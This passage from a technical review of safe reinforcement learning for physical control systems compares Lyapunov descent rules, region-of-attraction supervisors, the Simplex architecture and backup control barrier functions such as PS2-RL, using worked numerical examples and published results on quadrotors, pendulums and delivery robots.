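These two conditions contradict each other. When the terms of one run are added up, each L(s′) cancels the L(s) of the following step, leaving the final L minus the initial L, plus a sum that is never negative. The total therefore can't be below −α₂C, so an average of −ε or less requires T to be at most α₂C/ε. This bound is smaller than the ratio in the square brackets, so no T satisfies both conditions, and the theorem as stated applies to no policy.

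The remaining evidence is an experiment in which an agent balanced a pole on a simulated cart. Each policy update used 20 runs of up to 250 steps, while the theorem's length condition alone would have required more than 150,000 steps per run with the chosen settings. The new algorithm brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions. REINFORCE, the standard algorithm it extends, left the pole oscillating and failed to settle the cart. Han and colleagues' training method is therefore promising on one small task, but it does not yet have a valid guarantee.

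## Region-of-attraction limits compared with switching among Lyapunov-designed controllers

Perkins and Barto let an agent choose among its controllers, but every choice has to move the machine closer to the goal, as measured by the Lyapunov function. An agent confined to a region of attraction may also move away from the goal, as long as a backup policy can still bring the machine back. This permits many more actions than requiring progress at every choice, but it does not guarantee that the machine reaches the goal, and it depends more on knowing where the region ends.

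### A supervisor at the edge of the region

*A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems* (Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) applies the region rule to robots with too many state variables for Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid. The designer supplies a corrective controller that stabilises a resting state, and the safe region is a closed invariant part of that controller's region of attraction. The learning policy controls the robot inside this region. When the state reaches the boundary, a supervisor ends the trial, and the corrective controller brings the robot back to rest before the next trial. The supervisor uses only the state, so it works with any learning algorithm.

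For small systems, engineers can compute such a region with sum-of-squares programming. This technique proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and can use this to prove that a Lyapunov function decreases throughout a sublevel set. The computation becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows, so Zhou and colleagues start from a simplified system with only a few variables. For example, they model a humanoid robot as an inverted pendulum that represents the motion of its centre of mass.

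Many states of the real robot correspond to the same state of the simplified one, and some of them may be safe and others unsafe. The simplified region is therefore only an initial belief. The method divides the simplified state space into cells and gives each cell three numbers that add up to 1: the belief that the corresponding real states are safe, the belief that they are unsafe, and the remaining uncertainty. Each takeover tests one real state, because the corrective controller either recovers the robot or fails. As these results accumulate, they gradually replace the initial belief.

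In the paper's example, the initial belief that a cell is safe is 0.8, the belief that it is dangerous is 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 is uncertainty. After one successful recovery and one failure, the combined belief that it is safe falls to 0.59. A Gaussian process or neural network, trained on the recovery results and on estimates from the cells, then predicts the probability that the current state is safe. The learner stays in control only while this probability is above a threshold α. The permitted set can therefore grow or shrink during learning.

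On a simulated two-link pendulum, the supervisor started with a deliberately crude estimate of the region and came close to the true region after about 30 updates. This test used randomly chosen states and no learning agent. In a harder simulation, a small Crazyflie quadcopter learned to fly forward at 1 m/s, starting from a random policy. Its simplified state contained only its roll and pitch rates. In every version, the corrective controller also took over if the quadcopter dropped below 0.7 m.

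| Supervisor | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| **None (height limit only)** | 25% |
| **Trained on recovery results only, α = 0.5** | 58% |
| **Full method, α = 0.2** | 53% |
| **Full method, α = 0.5** | 77% |
| **Full method, α = 0.8** | 91% |

At the same threshold, the initial belief from the simplified system raised the success rate from 58 to 77 per cent. The strictest threshold prevented the most crashes but reduced the learner's final performance. Early in training, however, agents with a supervisor earned more reward than the agent without one, probably because the supervisor ended bad trials early.

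On a real Crazyflie quadcopter with α = 0.5, 89 per cent of recoveries succeeded. The learner here commanded angles and thrust instead of individual motor speeds, which made its task safer than the simulated one. Some failures were due to the simplification, which puts a level quadcopter and a steeply tilted one in the same cell if they rotate at the same rates. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, 79 per cent of recoveries succeeded. Its corrective controller could take only one step to regain balance, which kept the safe region small and limited how well the robot could learn to walk.

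Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, early on, the supervisor can learn about unsafe states only by visiting them. Their method therefore suits machines that can survive some failures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Zhou (2022) replaces the hand-picked simplification with a low-dimensional representation learned from simulations. This later method still corrects its safety estimates using the real system's behaviour.

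### What each rule permits

In the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −0.5 and 0.5, the descent rule requires each step to lower |x|. The region rule requires only that the next state satisfy |x| ≤ 2.4, since the controller clipped at 0.5 can recover from any such state.

| State | Descent rule permits | Region rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0.2** | Between −0.44 and −0.04 | Everything |
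| **x = 1** | −0.5 to just under −0.2 | Everything |
| **x = 2** | −0.5 to just under −0.4 | −0.5 to 0 |
| **x = 2.4** | −0.5 to just under −0.48 | −0.5 to −0.48 |

The descent rule permits an average of 24 per cent of the possible commands across all states in the region, and the region rule permits 83 per cent. The difference almost disappears at the edge of the region, where both rules require a nearly full push towards the origin.

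The extra freedom matters most when the task is something other than reaching the equilibrium. The Crazyflie's corrective controller makes it hover, but the quadcopter's task was to fly forward. A rule that always required progress towards hovering would have prevented it from doing so. To use the descent rule, the designer would need a different Lyapunov function that measures the distance from steady forward flight.

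In discrete time, a single action can take the state out of the region. A supervisor that checks only the current state must therefore take over once |x| exceeds about 1.58, beyond which one step can leave the region. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend a margin that depends on how often the controller acts. Predicting the next state allows a smaller margin but requires a model.

### Staying safe without arriving

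Under the region rule, the learner can keep the state at x = 2 forever by choosing u = −0.4 at every step. Each step satisfies the rule, so the backup never takes over, whereas the descent rule excludes this action.

The descent rule guarantees arrival only if each step lowers the Lyapunov function by at least a fixed amount, as Perkins and Barto's Theorem 1 requires. If every step must lower |x| by at least 0.02, the agent comes within 0.1 of the goal in at most 120 steps from anywhere in the region. This requirement excludes slightly more actions than descent alone; at x = 2, for example, u must be −0.42 or lower.

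The region rule can guarantee arrival near the goal if the backup eventually takes over permanently. The backup controller, clipped at 0.5, needs at most 19 steps to bring any state in the region within 0.1 of the goal. If it takes over after 100 steps, the state is that close by step 119. This guarantee comes only from the backup, so the learner can take any actions that keep the state in the region before the takeover.

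### When the certificate is false

Suppose the designer believes the motor can push with a strength of 0.5, but it can reach only 0.45. The true region of attraction then ends at |x| = 2.25, where 1.2 × 2.25 − 0.45 = 2.25. The certificate for |x| ≤ 2.4 is therefore false, and the region rule can take the machine from a safe state to one from which it cannot recover. At x = 2, for example, the rule permits u = 0, which takes the state to 2.4. The backup then pushes at full strength, but the state goes to 2.43, 2.47 and 2.51 and never returns.

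The descent rule relies on the same wrong value but does less harm here. From x = 2, every command it permits still produces a push of more than 0.4, so |x| falls. Every permitted command also reduces |x| from any other nonzero state with |x| below 2.25. The agent therefore cannot move from inside that range to beyond 2.25, and the machine is in danger only if it starts there.

Other errors make both rules fail. If the growth factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the true region ends at 1.67. At x = 1, the descent rule permits u = −0.21, which takes the state to 1.09. An agent that keeps choosing the weakest permitted push increases |x| by almost 10 per cent a step and soon leaves the region.

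### Descent against a safety threshold

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compare similar rules experimentally in *Learning When to Act*. Their agents choose both a command and how long to hold it, because fewer updates save computation and communication. A monitor predicts how far the machine will tilt by the next update. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a linear-quadratic regulator takes over and acts at the shortest permitted interval. Engineers call this combination of monitor and backup run-time assurance. Below the threshold, the agent is rewarded for lowering the Lyapunov function but is not required to do so.

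The comparison method always uses the regulator's command. Under its descent rule, it holds each command for the longest available time over which a model predicts that the Lyapunov function will fall at a set rate. The table gives the average time between updates and the size of the deviations from equilibrium, measured as the square root of the total squared deviation over a 50-second run.

| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Quadrotor in a plane |
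|---|---|---|---|
| **Time between updates, descent rule** | 0.202 s | 0.212 s | 0.080 s |
| **Time between updates, learned policy** | 0.397 s | 0.317 s | 0.290 s |
| **Deviation, descent rule** | 0.026 (angle) | 0.065 (position) | 0.160 (position) |
| **Deviation, learned policy** | 0.605 (angle) | 1.637 (position) | 2.640 (position) |

The learned policies needed far fewer updates, but their deviations were 16 to 25 times as large. The wider limit accounts for only part of this difference, because the agents also learned their commands and received a reward for waiting. Adaptive timing was essential, since the regulator alone, acting at a fixed interval equal to the learned policy's average, failed on all three machines within a few seconds.

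The monitor also improved training. Without it, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart. When Haroon and colleagues replaced the takeovers with an adjustable penalty, the best agents had shorter intervals and violated the safety condition on up to 35 per cent of steps.

The proof covers much less than these results, because it applies only to a linear model while the backup is in control and within its command limits. Under these conditions the Lyapunov function never rises, but the tilt can still grow for a while as other deviations shrink. Even this guarantee fails on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. With a shortest interval of 0.04 seconds, the backup makes the linear model unstable, and some deviations grow by about 19 per cent per update.

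The trained agent nevertheless flew this quadrotor without the backup ever taking over, even when the quadrotor's mass changed by 30 per cent or disturbances affected its thrust. The learned policy therefore kept the quadrotor safe in these tests. If the monitor had switched to the backup, the backup might have made the flight less safe.

### How stable controllers can become unstable together

A region of attraction describes what happens while one controller stays in charge. It does not tell us what happens if several controllers take turns. Suppose two controllers produce the linear systems x(t+1) = Ax(t) and x(t+1) = Bx(t), with

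A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]],

where each inner bracket is a row. B is the transpose of A. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so each controller alone brings every state to the origin. Both regions of attraction are the whole plane, and a supervisor that checked only these regions would allow any switch at any time.

If the system starts at (0, 1) and alternates between the two, beginning with A, the state goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.13) and (4.5, 19.06). After four steps it is almost 20 times as far from the origin as at the start. The product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so in the long run the distance grows by that factor every two steps.

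A adds twice the second coordinate to the first. If A keeps running, the first coordinate rises to 2, stays there for one more step, and then shrinks towards zero. But if the system switches to B at the peak, B adds twice the first coordinate to the second. Each controller amplifies the temporary growth the other has just caused, before that growth can die away.

One remedy is to use a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller, as in Perkins and Barto's design. If the 2 in each matrix were 0.7, the squared distance from the origin would be such a function, and the system would be stable under any order of switching. No such function exists for the original matrices, because it would have to decrease at every step of a run in which the state diverges.

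Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps each controller active until its temporary growth has died away. If A and B alternate every four steps, the distance can still grow by 0.8 per cent per eight-step round. With at least five steps each, the state always ends a controller's active period closer to the origin than it began, so the system is stable. However, the supervisor must then keep a controller running for the full dwell time even when another would be better. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) mentions a third option, in which each controller has its own Lyapunov function and the supervisor ensures that the active function's value decreases at each switch.

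In 1999, Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek took a different approach, called sequential composition, to control a robot that bats a ball with a paddle. Each controller's goal lies inside the region of attraction of the next controller. The robot uses one controller until the state enters the next one's region, then switches and does not go back. The number of switches is finite, so the robot ends up using the last controller, which brings the state to the final goal. Russ Tedrake's LQR-trees algorithm, introduced in 2009, builds such chains automatically. It plans trajectories that lead to the goal or join an existing trajectory, adds a linear-quadratic regulator to each, and certifies a region around it.

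In the one-dimensional system, the controller clipped at 0.2 works only from |x| < 1, but the one clipped at 0.5 can bring the state into that range. From x = 2, the stronger controller brings |x| below 1 in seven steps, and the gentler one can then take over.

The safety filters described earlier prevent divergence in another way, because every step ends inside one invariant set.

### The Simplex architecture

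Zhou and colleagues' supervisor follows the pattern of the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating the controllers of running machines. A high-performance controller without a safety proof normally operates the machine, and a monitor determines when to switch to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simpler controller does not have to do everything the high-performance one can.

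Unnecessary takeovers interrupt the task, so later versions are designed to reduce them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a version called Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex controller. Jäger and colleagues instead enlarge the region in which the monitor can leave the high-performance controller in control, by using several backups and adapting the region to the road ahead.

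Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a path. For each backup, they first find an ellipsoid of states near the path in which neighbouring trajectories converge for every path curvature considered. They then divide the state space into cells and bound all trajectories that start in each cell. A cell is safe if these trajectories stay within the 1 m limit and enter the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds. The analysis took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop.

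Left and right bends have different safe cells, so a region valid for every bend is smaller than one valid only for the bend ahead. The robot therefore estimates the upcoming curvature and combines the stored results only for the curvatures it may encounter. This gives a larger region with little computation. The monitor's decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, while the robot sends a new command every 50 milliseconds.

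The robot has a slow backup controller that drives at 1 m/s and a fast one that drives at 1.5 m/s. The slow one can recover from more states. The monitor accepts an action if at least one backup can recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, control can pass from the slow backup to the fast one once the fast one's region contains the predicted state, but not back.

Adding a second backup brought a modest benefit in simulation. In each of 1,000 runs per setup, a fault reversed the steering for three seconds. The robot never deviated by more than 0.98 m. The monitor took over at an average deviation of 0.44 m with both backups, 0.41 m with only the slow one and 0.39 m with only the fast one. Recovery took an average of 2.5 seconds with both, 2.8 with only the slow one and 2.3 with only the fast one.

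These simulations used the same equations as the certificate, but the real robot did not follow those equations closely enough. When the monitor predicted only one command period (0.05 seconds) ahead, every setup broke the limit, with deviations of up to 11.4 m.

| Prediction | Slow backup | Fast backup | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05 s** | Up to 11.4 m | Up to 9.5 m | Up to 10.8 m |
| **0.25 s** | Up to 1.7 m | Up to 2.3 m | Up to 2.0 m |
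| **0.5 s** | Up to 0.94 m | Up to 0.94 m | Up to 1.11 m |
| **0.75 s** | Up to 0.57 m | Up to 0.68 m | Up to 0.58 m |

With predictions that looked 0.5 seconds ahead, either backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but using both together failed in 3 of 43 takeovers. Jäger and colleagues attribute these failures to direct switches to the fast backup during a recovery. The chain is valid only if the fast backup's certified region is correct on the real machine. Longer predictions make the monitor intervene earlier, but tests determined how long they had to be, so the proof does not cover this margin.

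Finally, a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver steered the robot on an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and a backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The network did not learn during these runs, so they do not test the method with an exploring agent.

### Certifying larger regions

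A larger certified region lets the learner act longer before the backup interrupts. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver verified a controller that levitates an iron ball. The Lyapunov function also decreased at states outside the certified region, which suggests that the true region of attraction is larger.

Neural networks can represent Lyapunov functions whose sublevel sets fit the true region of attraction better than ellipsoids do. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the method of training a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. In their method, a solver searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions.

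Many such methods first look for a set where the Lyapunov function decreases, then fit a sublevel set inside it. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, instead train the function to enlarge the final region directly. A grid point counts towards the region only if the function decreases there and at every grid point with an equal or lower value. Training maximises a smooth approximation of this count. A solver then checks a small cube around each counted point. If it finds a violation, the algorithm removes that point and all points with higher values.

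Rounding errors make such checks unreliable near the origin, where the function changes very little. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos avoid this by adding a quadratic term for which they can prove a decrease by hand in a small ball around the origin. On a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test, the region they found was larger than those from two quadratic functions and came close to the true one. They tested only two systems, each with two state variables, and their method needs a grid, as Berkenkamp and colleagues' does.

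*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) replaces the exhaustive check with a statistical one. In continuous time, V must have a negative rate of change at every state in the region except the origin. SCORE runs many randomised searches for the state where this rate is highest. It divides the results into blocks, keeps the highest value from each, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. SCORE accepts the region if a confidence bound on the upper end is below zero and the fit passes a further test.

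On the Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the true region of attraction. SCORE certified 83 per cent with the same Lyapunov function but only 37 per cent with a simpler function of its own, so the choice of function made a larger difference than the statistical check.

SCORE also accepted a region for a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, while the other methods reached between 2 and 20 variables in that time. But this system was linear, so an engineer can establish its stability from its eigenvalues. The test shows that the computation scales, but it doesn't show that SCORE can certify a complex robot.

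The confidence level holds only if the searches sample the region well enough, which Zanotta and colleagues say they cannot generally verify. If every search misses a narrow peak, the certificate may be false. The upper end of the fitted distribution is also harder to estimate in high dimensions. According to the paper's formulas, for an ordinary rounded peak, this upper end lies one scale unit above the location parameter in two dimensions, but 250 units above it in 500 dimensions. A small error in the fitted shape can then greatly change the bound.

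For discrete-time systems, Li and colleagues check directly that the next state stays inside the verified area. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, instead use the Lyapunov function V to rule out jumps outside it. They verify that V decreases at each step from any state in a box, then surround the box with a margin wide enough to contain every possible next state. If c* is the lowest value of V in the margin, any sublevel set inside the box with a level below c* is invariant, because V would have to rise to at least c* for the state to jump into the margin.

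Their algorithm enlarges the region by verifying successive rings around the box, without retraining the controller or the function. The solver excludes a small neighbourhood of the origin, so the certificate can show that the state comes close to the goal, but not that it converges to it.

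## A learned backup policy around a small certified region

Certifying a large region is difficult when a machine has many state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) therefore certifies only a small region around an equilibrium. Its method, PS2-RL, trains a neural network to steer the machine back into this region and simulates that return at every step to work out which actions are safe. On a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, PS2-RL broke no limit in 10,000 test episodes. It also followed the intended path more closely than any other method that was equally safe.

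### A set defined by simulated returns

PS2-RL builds on backup control barrier functions, explained step by step in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021). The designer supplies a base set, where a known controller can keep the machine forever, and a backup policy for states outside it. A state is recoverable if, in simulation, the backup policy takes the machine from that state into the base set within a fixed time (the horizon) without breaking a safety limit.

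The set of recoverable states is control-invariant. If the machine follows the backup policy from a recoverable state, each later state is fewer steps from the base set, so it is recoverable too. Once the machine reaches the base set, the base controller keeps it there.

In the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −0.5 and 0.5 and a limit of 2.4 on |x|, the base set can be |x| ≤ 0.7 with the controller u = −0.7x. Suppose the backup policy pushes towards the origin with constant strength outside this set. The table gives the largest recoverable |x|.

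| Horizon | Backup pushes with 0.5 | Backup pushes with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **0 steps** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **5 steps** | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| **10 steps** | 2.21 | 0.95 |
| **20 steps** | 2.40 | 0.99 |

A longer horizon never shrinks the set, but it requires more computation at every step. It also cannot make up for a weak backup, which never recovers the machine from states with |x| ≥ 1.

The invariance argument holds even if the backup policy is poor, so a learned backup needs no certificate of its own. If the network fails to return the system to the base set in simulation, the starting state does not count as recoverable. If the network always pushed away from the origin, only states in the base set would count as recoverable. The learner would then have almost no freedom, but the guarantee would still hold. Errors in the network therefore reduce performance without affecting the guarantee,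 but the system can become unsafe if the simulation is wrong.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes this construction as expanding the base set dynamically online, but only the computation happens online, as in online shielding.

### From recoverable states to permitted actions

Model predictive shielding uses simulated returns to accept or reject a proposed action, while a backup control barrier function sets a condition that any action must meet. The software simulates the return from the current state and calculates how each point on it would shift if the machine acted differently now. Each point has a margin to the safety limits, and the end point also has a margin inside the base set. The machine may take any action under which no margin shrinks too fast for its current size.

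Chen and colleagues use the example of an object that must stop before it reaches a barrier. If the object is a car travelling at 10 m/s and the backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop. Suppose the filter lets each margin shrink by at most four times its own size per second, one of the settings Yun and colleagues used. At 15 m from the barrier, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². At 12.5 m, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 11 m, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 10 m, it must brake at the full 5 m/s². A backup policy that braked at only 2.5 m/s² would need 20 m to stop the car, so the filter would have to restrict the car much earlier.

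The backup's own action always satisfies the condition, because if the car brakes as simulated, the rest of the simulated return and its margins stay the same. The quadratic program that finds the nearest permitted action therefore always has a solution from a recoverable state. Ordinary barrier functions do not ensure this when commands are limited.

Simulating the return also solves a problem with limits on position. The distance to the barrier shrinks at a rate that depends on the car's speed, not its present acceleration, so a simple barrier condition on distance doesn't limit acceleration. The simulated car's stopping point does depend on the present acceleration, so a condition on that point can limit it.

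### How PS2-RL learns

To build the base set, Yun and colleagues design a linear-quadratic regulator and derive a quadratic Lyapunov function V from it. They then choose a sublevel set of V that lies within the safety limits and in which the regulator's commands never exceed what the motors can deliver. These sets are small. In the first experiment, a vehicle may drift up to 1.8 m from the centre of its lane, but the base set extends only 0.21 m to either side.

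In the first phase, a network learns to reach the base set. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by the number of steps taken, and nothing if it breaks a limit first. With the discount factor of 0.92 used for the vehicle, arriving after 5 steps is worth 0.66 and arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.29. The optimal policy therefore arrives safely in the fewest possible steps. Because a state is recoverable only if the backup arrives within the horizon, this policy would also have the largest recoverable set for every horizon, though the trained network only approximates it.

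The network violates limits during training, so this phase should take place in a simulator. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already trained neural backup policies without such violations. Its method adds each new policy to a collection of backups, and a state counts as recoverable if at least one backup can bring the system back.

In the second phase, Yun and colleagues freeze the backup and train a separate policy for the actual task. Its last layer, the control-invariant layer, replaces each proposed command with the nearest permitted one. This is action projection with the filter inside the policy. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the network before this layer, and the layer keeps the machine safe from the first step of this phase.

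The permitted set stays the same throughout the second phase, although the software recomputes it at each step. Yun and colleagues prove that an ideal solution is the best policy among those that satisfy the backup's conditions. It is also the best safe policy overall if at least one of the best safe policies satisfies those conditions. A poor backup can exclude all of the best safe policies, and further training of the task policy cannot make them permitted.

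### Two paths that lead outside the limits

In both experiments, the agent is given a path that it cannot follow safely. In the first, a simulated unicycle (a simple vehicle model with a lateral position, a speed and a heading) should weave 2.5 m to either side of the lane's centre, but the limit is 1.8 m. Even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly within the limit, and stayed at the limit wherever the path went beyond it, would have a lateral error of about 0.35 m. In the second, a simulated quadrotor should fly a vertical loop with a full flip. The loop reaches a height of 3.5 m, but the ceiling is at 3 m.

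Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each result in 1,000 episodes. They compared PS2-RL with seven alternatives:

- PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup instead of a learned one.
- Model predictive shielding, with its own learned recovery policy.
- CBF-RL, which filters actions with a barrier function and adds a term to the reward that discourages unsafe proposals.
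- SAC with a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the limits.
- SAC with the Lagrangian method.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO).

The errors in the table are root-mean-square values, averaged over the middle half of the ten seeds.

| | Unicycle: lateral error | Unicycle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PS2-RL, learned backup** | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
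| **PS2-RL, hand-designed backup** | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| **Model predictive shielding** | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| **CBF-RL** | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| **SAC, high penalty** | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| **SAC, low penalty** | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| **SAC, Lagrangian** | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| **CPO** | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

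On the unicycle, the low-penalty and Lagrangian agents followed the path as closely as PS2-RL, but only by leaving the lane in most episodes. The high-penalty agent nearly matched PS2-RL on safety, with no violations on the unicycle and a worst violation of 4 mm on the quadrotor. But its errors were about twice as large as PS2-RL's, and nothing guarantees that the next training run will be as safe.

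On the unicycle, PS2-RL's learned backup led to a larger speed error than the hand-designed one (0.80 m/s against 0.43 m/s). The reward weighted lateral errors far more heavily than speed errors, so this was a good trade for the task as defined.

Some of the comparisons were set up in ways that favour PS2-RL. Most of the other methods used PS2-RL's training settings wherever these applied, rather than settings tuned for them. The version of CBF-RL for the quadrotor could correct only the thrust, because its barrier condition did not depend on the commands that rotate the vehicle. Model predictive shielding violated the safety constraints on the unicycle, which is puzzling because the shield should never fail if its model is exact and the vehicle starts in a state its recovery policy can handle. Yun and colleagues suspect rapid switching between the policies. Another possible cause is the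 starting states, which were selected for all methods using PS2-RL's backup policy and may have included some that the shield's recovery policy could not handle.

### How much the learned backup adds

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of PS2-RL, because they differ only in the backup. On the unicycle, the learned backup could recover from 33 per cent of the states within the lane and heading limits at speeds of up to 12 m/s, compared with 23 per cent for the hand-designed backup. The learned backup could also recover from 99 per cent of the states that the hand-designed one could.

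The share is low partly because the horizon is only one second. In a separate test, Yun and colleagues trained a backup with a three-second horizon and compared the resulting set with a numerical computation of the largest control-invariant set. At 5 m/s, the learned set covered 98 per cent of the largest set. Chen and colleagues had likewise concluded that a good backup policy can come close to the largest set in many practical problems.

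A quadrotor with ten state variables has too many states for such a comparison. Yun and colleagues instead sampled states near the path flown by an agent trained without safety limits.

| Sampled states | Recoverable, hand-designed backup | Recoverable, learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Along the path, away from the ceiling** | 77.7% | 96.1% |
| **Within 0.25 m of the ceiling** | 35.5% | 69.3% |
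| **Below the unsafe top of the loop** | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| **All samples** | 60% | 84% |

The gains are largest in the states the task requires. With the hand-designed backup, the quadrotor has to cut the loop short because it cannot recover from many states near the ceiling.

A better hand-designed backup might narrow the gap, at least on the unicycle, where the alternative was just the linear regulator from the base set. Engineers can also enlarge the base set itself. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) does this without learning, by computing a larger invariant set and a controller for it. Yun and colleagues did not compare PS2-RL with this approach, which scales poorly as state variables are added.

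### Training with and without the layer

Two further tests on the quadrotor separate the layer's effect on safety from its effect on learning. Each ran for 1,000 episodes and used the policy that tracked best among the ten trained.

When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in every episode, and its largest overshoot per episode averaged 0.49 m. The network had come to depend on the layer, as can happen when agents are trained with a filter.

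In the second test, they took an agent trained without safety limits and added the layer only for the test flights. Every episode was safe, but the quadrotor followed the path less accurately than the full method. Training through the layer reduced the errors in position, speed and attitude by 41 to 45 per cent. (The paper describes the policy with the late addition as 41 to 45 per cent worse. Relative to the full method, its errors were actually 69 to 82 per cent higher.)

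Some of that improvement may come from extra training, because the full method started from this same unrestricted agent and trained it for another 1.5 million steps. A fairer test would also have trained the unrestricted agent for 1.5 million more steps before adding the layer.

### Training time and running time

All the costs below are for a single V100, a graphics processor released in 2017.

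| | Unicycle | Quadrotor, ceiling only | Quadrotor, ceiling and two walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training the backup** | 14 minutes | 40 minutes | 43 minutes |
| **Training the task policy** | 4.35 hours | 12.75 hours | 14.38 hours |
| **Computing one command** | 0.34 ms | 0.62 ms | 0.82 ms |
| **Time between commands** | 50 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |

The last column shows an extra experiment in which walls also confined the quadrotor to within 1 m of the loop's centre. All 10,000 episodes were safe, with a position error of 0.74 m. The walls increased the number of conditions in the quadratic program from 110 to 312, but the time per command rose by only about a third.

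These times are low because PS2-RL needs no grid over the states. It simulates one return to the certified region at a time, and the computation needed to find how that return shifts grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Training the backup policy still requires enough runs starting from the relevant states. The largest system tested had ten state variables.

### What the guarantee assumes

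The theorem requires exactly known dynamics and no random disturbances. The experiments met these conditions because the layer predicted each return with the same equations that simulated the machine. The perfect safety record therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how it handles model errors, such as motors weaker than those in the model. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations. The conditions on the action would then be approximate, so the designer would have to add safety margins.

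The machine must also start in a recoverable state. In the experiments, the software simulated the backup policy from each possible starting state and discarded the states from which the policy failed.

The machine holds each command until the next one, so commands must be frequent. At 20 commands a second, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers half a metre between decisions. The layer also checks the simulated return only at separate moments. The theorem covers the time in between if the sampling is "sufficiently fast", but the paper does not calculate that rate for the unicycle or the quadrotor. The 100 per cent figures are based only on violations at the sampled moments.

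*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a backup controller as continuously differentiable because the filter has to calculate how the return changes with the action. PS2-RL's backup switches from the network to the linear regulator at the edge of the base set, where the command can jump. Yun and colleagues assume that the return is differentiable but do not show that it remains so across this switch.

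The base set also needs a more complete check, because every simulated return relies on that set being invariant. The theorem proves that V falls throughout some small sublevel set, but does not establish how small the set must be. Yun and colleagues report that the sets they chose satisfy the safety and motor limits, but they do not report checking that V falls there under the full nonlinear dynamics. This is unlikely to matter for the unicycle, whose motion inside the base set is almost linear. But the quadrotor's settings imply a base set that includes tilts of roughly 70 degrees. At that angle, hover thrust supports only about a third of the machine's weight, and a linear approximation is poor.

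Yun and colleagues leave hardware tests, uncertain dynamics and limits based on camera images to future work. No hardware test of PS2-RL or published reply to it seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Other ways to use a backup

A filter of this kind can interfere even when the task policy is safe, because its test for each action is whether the backup could take over almost immediately. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare it with gatekeeper, a method that also tests switching to the backup later. In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through. The robot's backup was to retreat into a side pocket. With gatekeeper, the task controller stayed in charge for 87.5 per cent of the steps and the robot reached its goal. The task controller was in charge for 55.3 per cent of the steps with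 model predictive shielding and 28.8 per cent with a backup control barrier function, and the robot did not reach its goal with either method.

A better backup reduces this problem. If the machine can safely continue and switch later, some sequence of actions leads back to the base set, and an ideal backup with a long enough horizon would find one. PS2-RL's learned backup is a step toward this ideal, but its horizons in the tracking experiments were only one and two seconds. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) instead enlarges the set while the system runs, so the permitted set changes over time.

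*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes backup filters for altering the task policy's commands and for relying on certificates that give only a yes or no, without a rate of convergence or a margin for error. It instead certifies a tube around a recovery trajectory, within which a trusted controller converges at a known rate despite limited disturbances and model errors. The task policy runs unaltered until a monitor switches control to the trusted controller.

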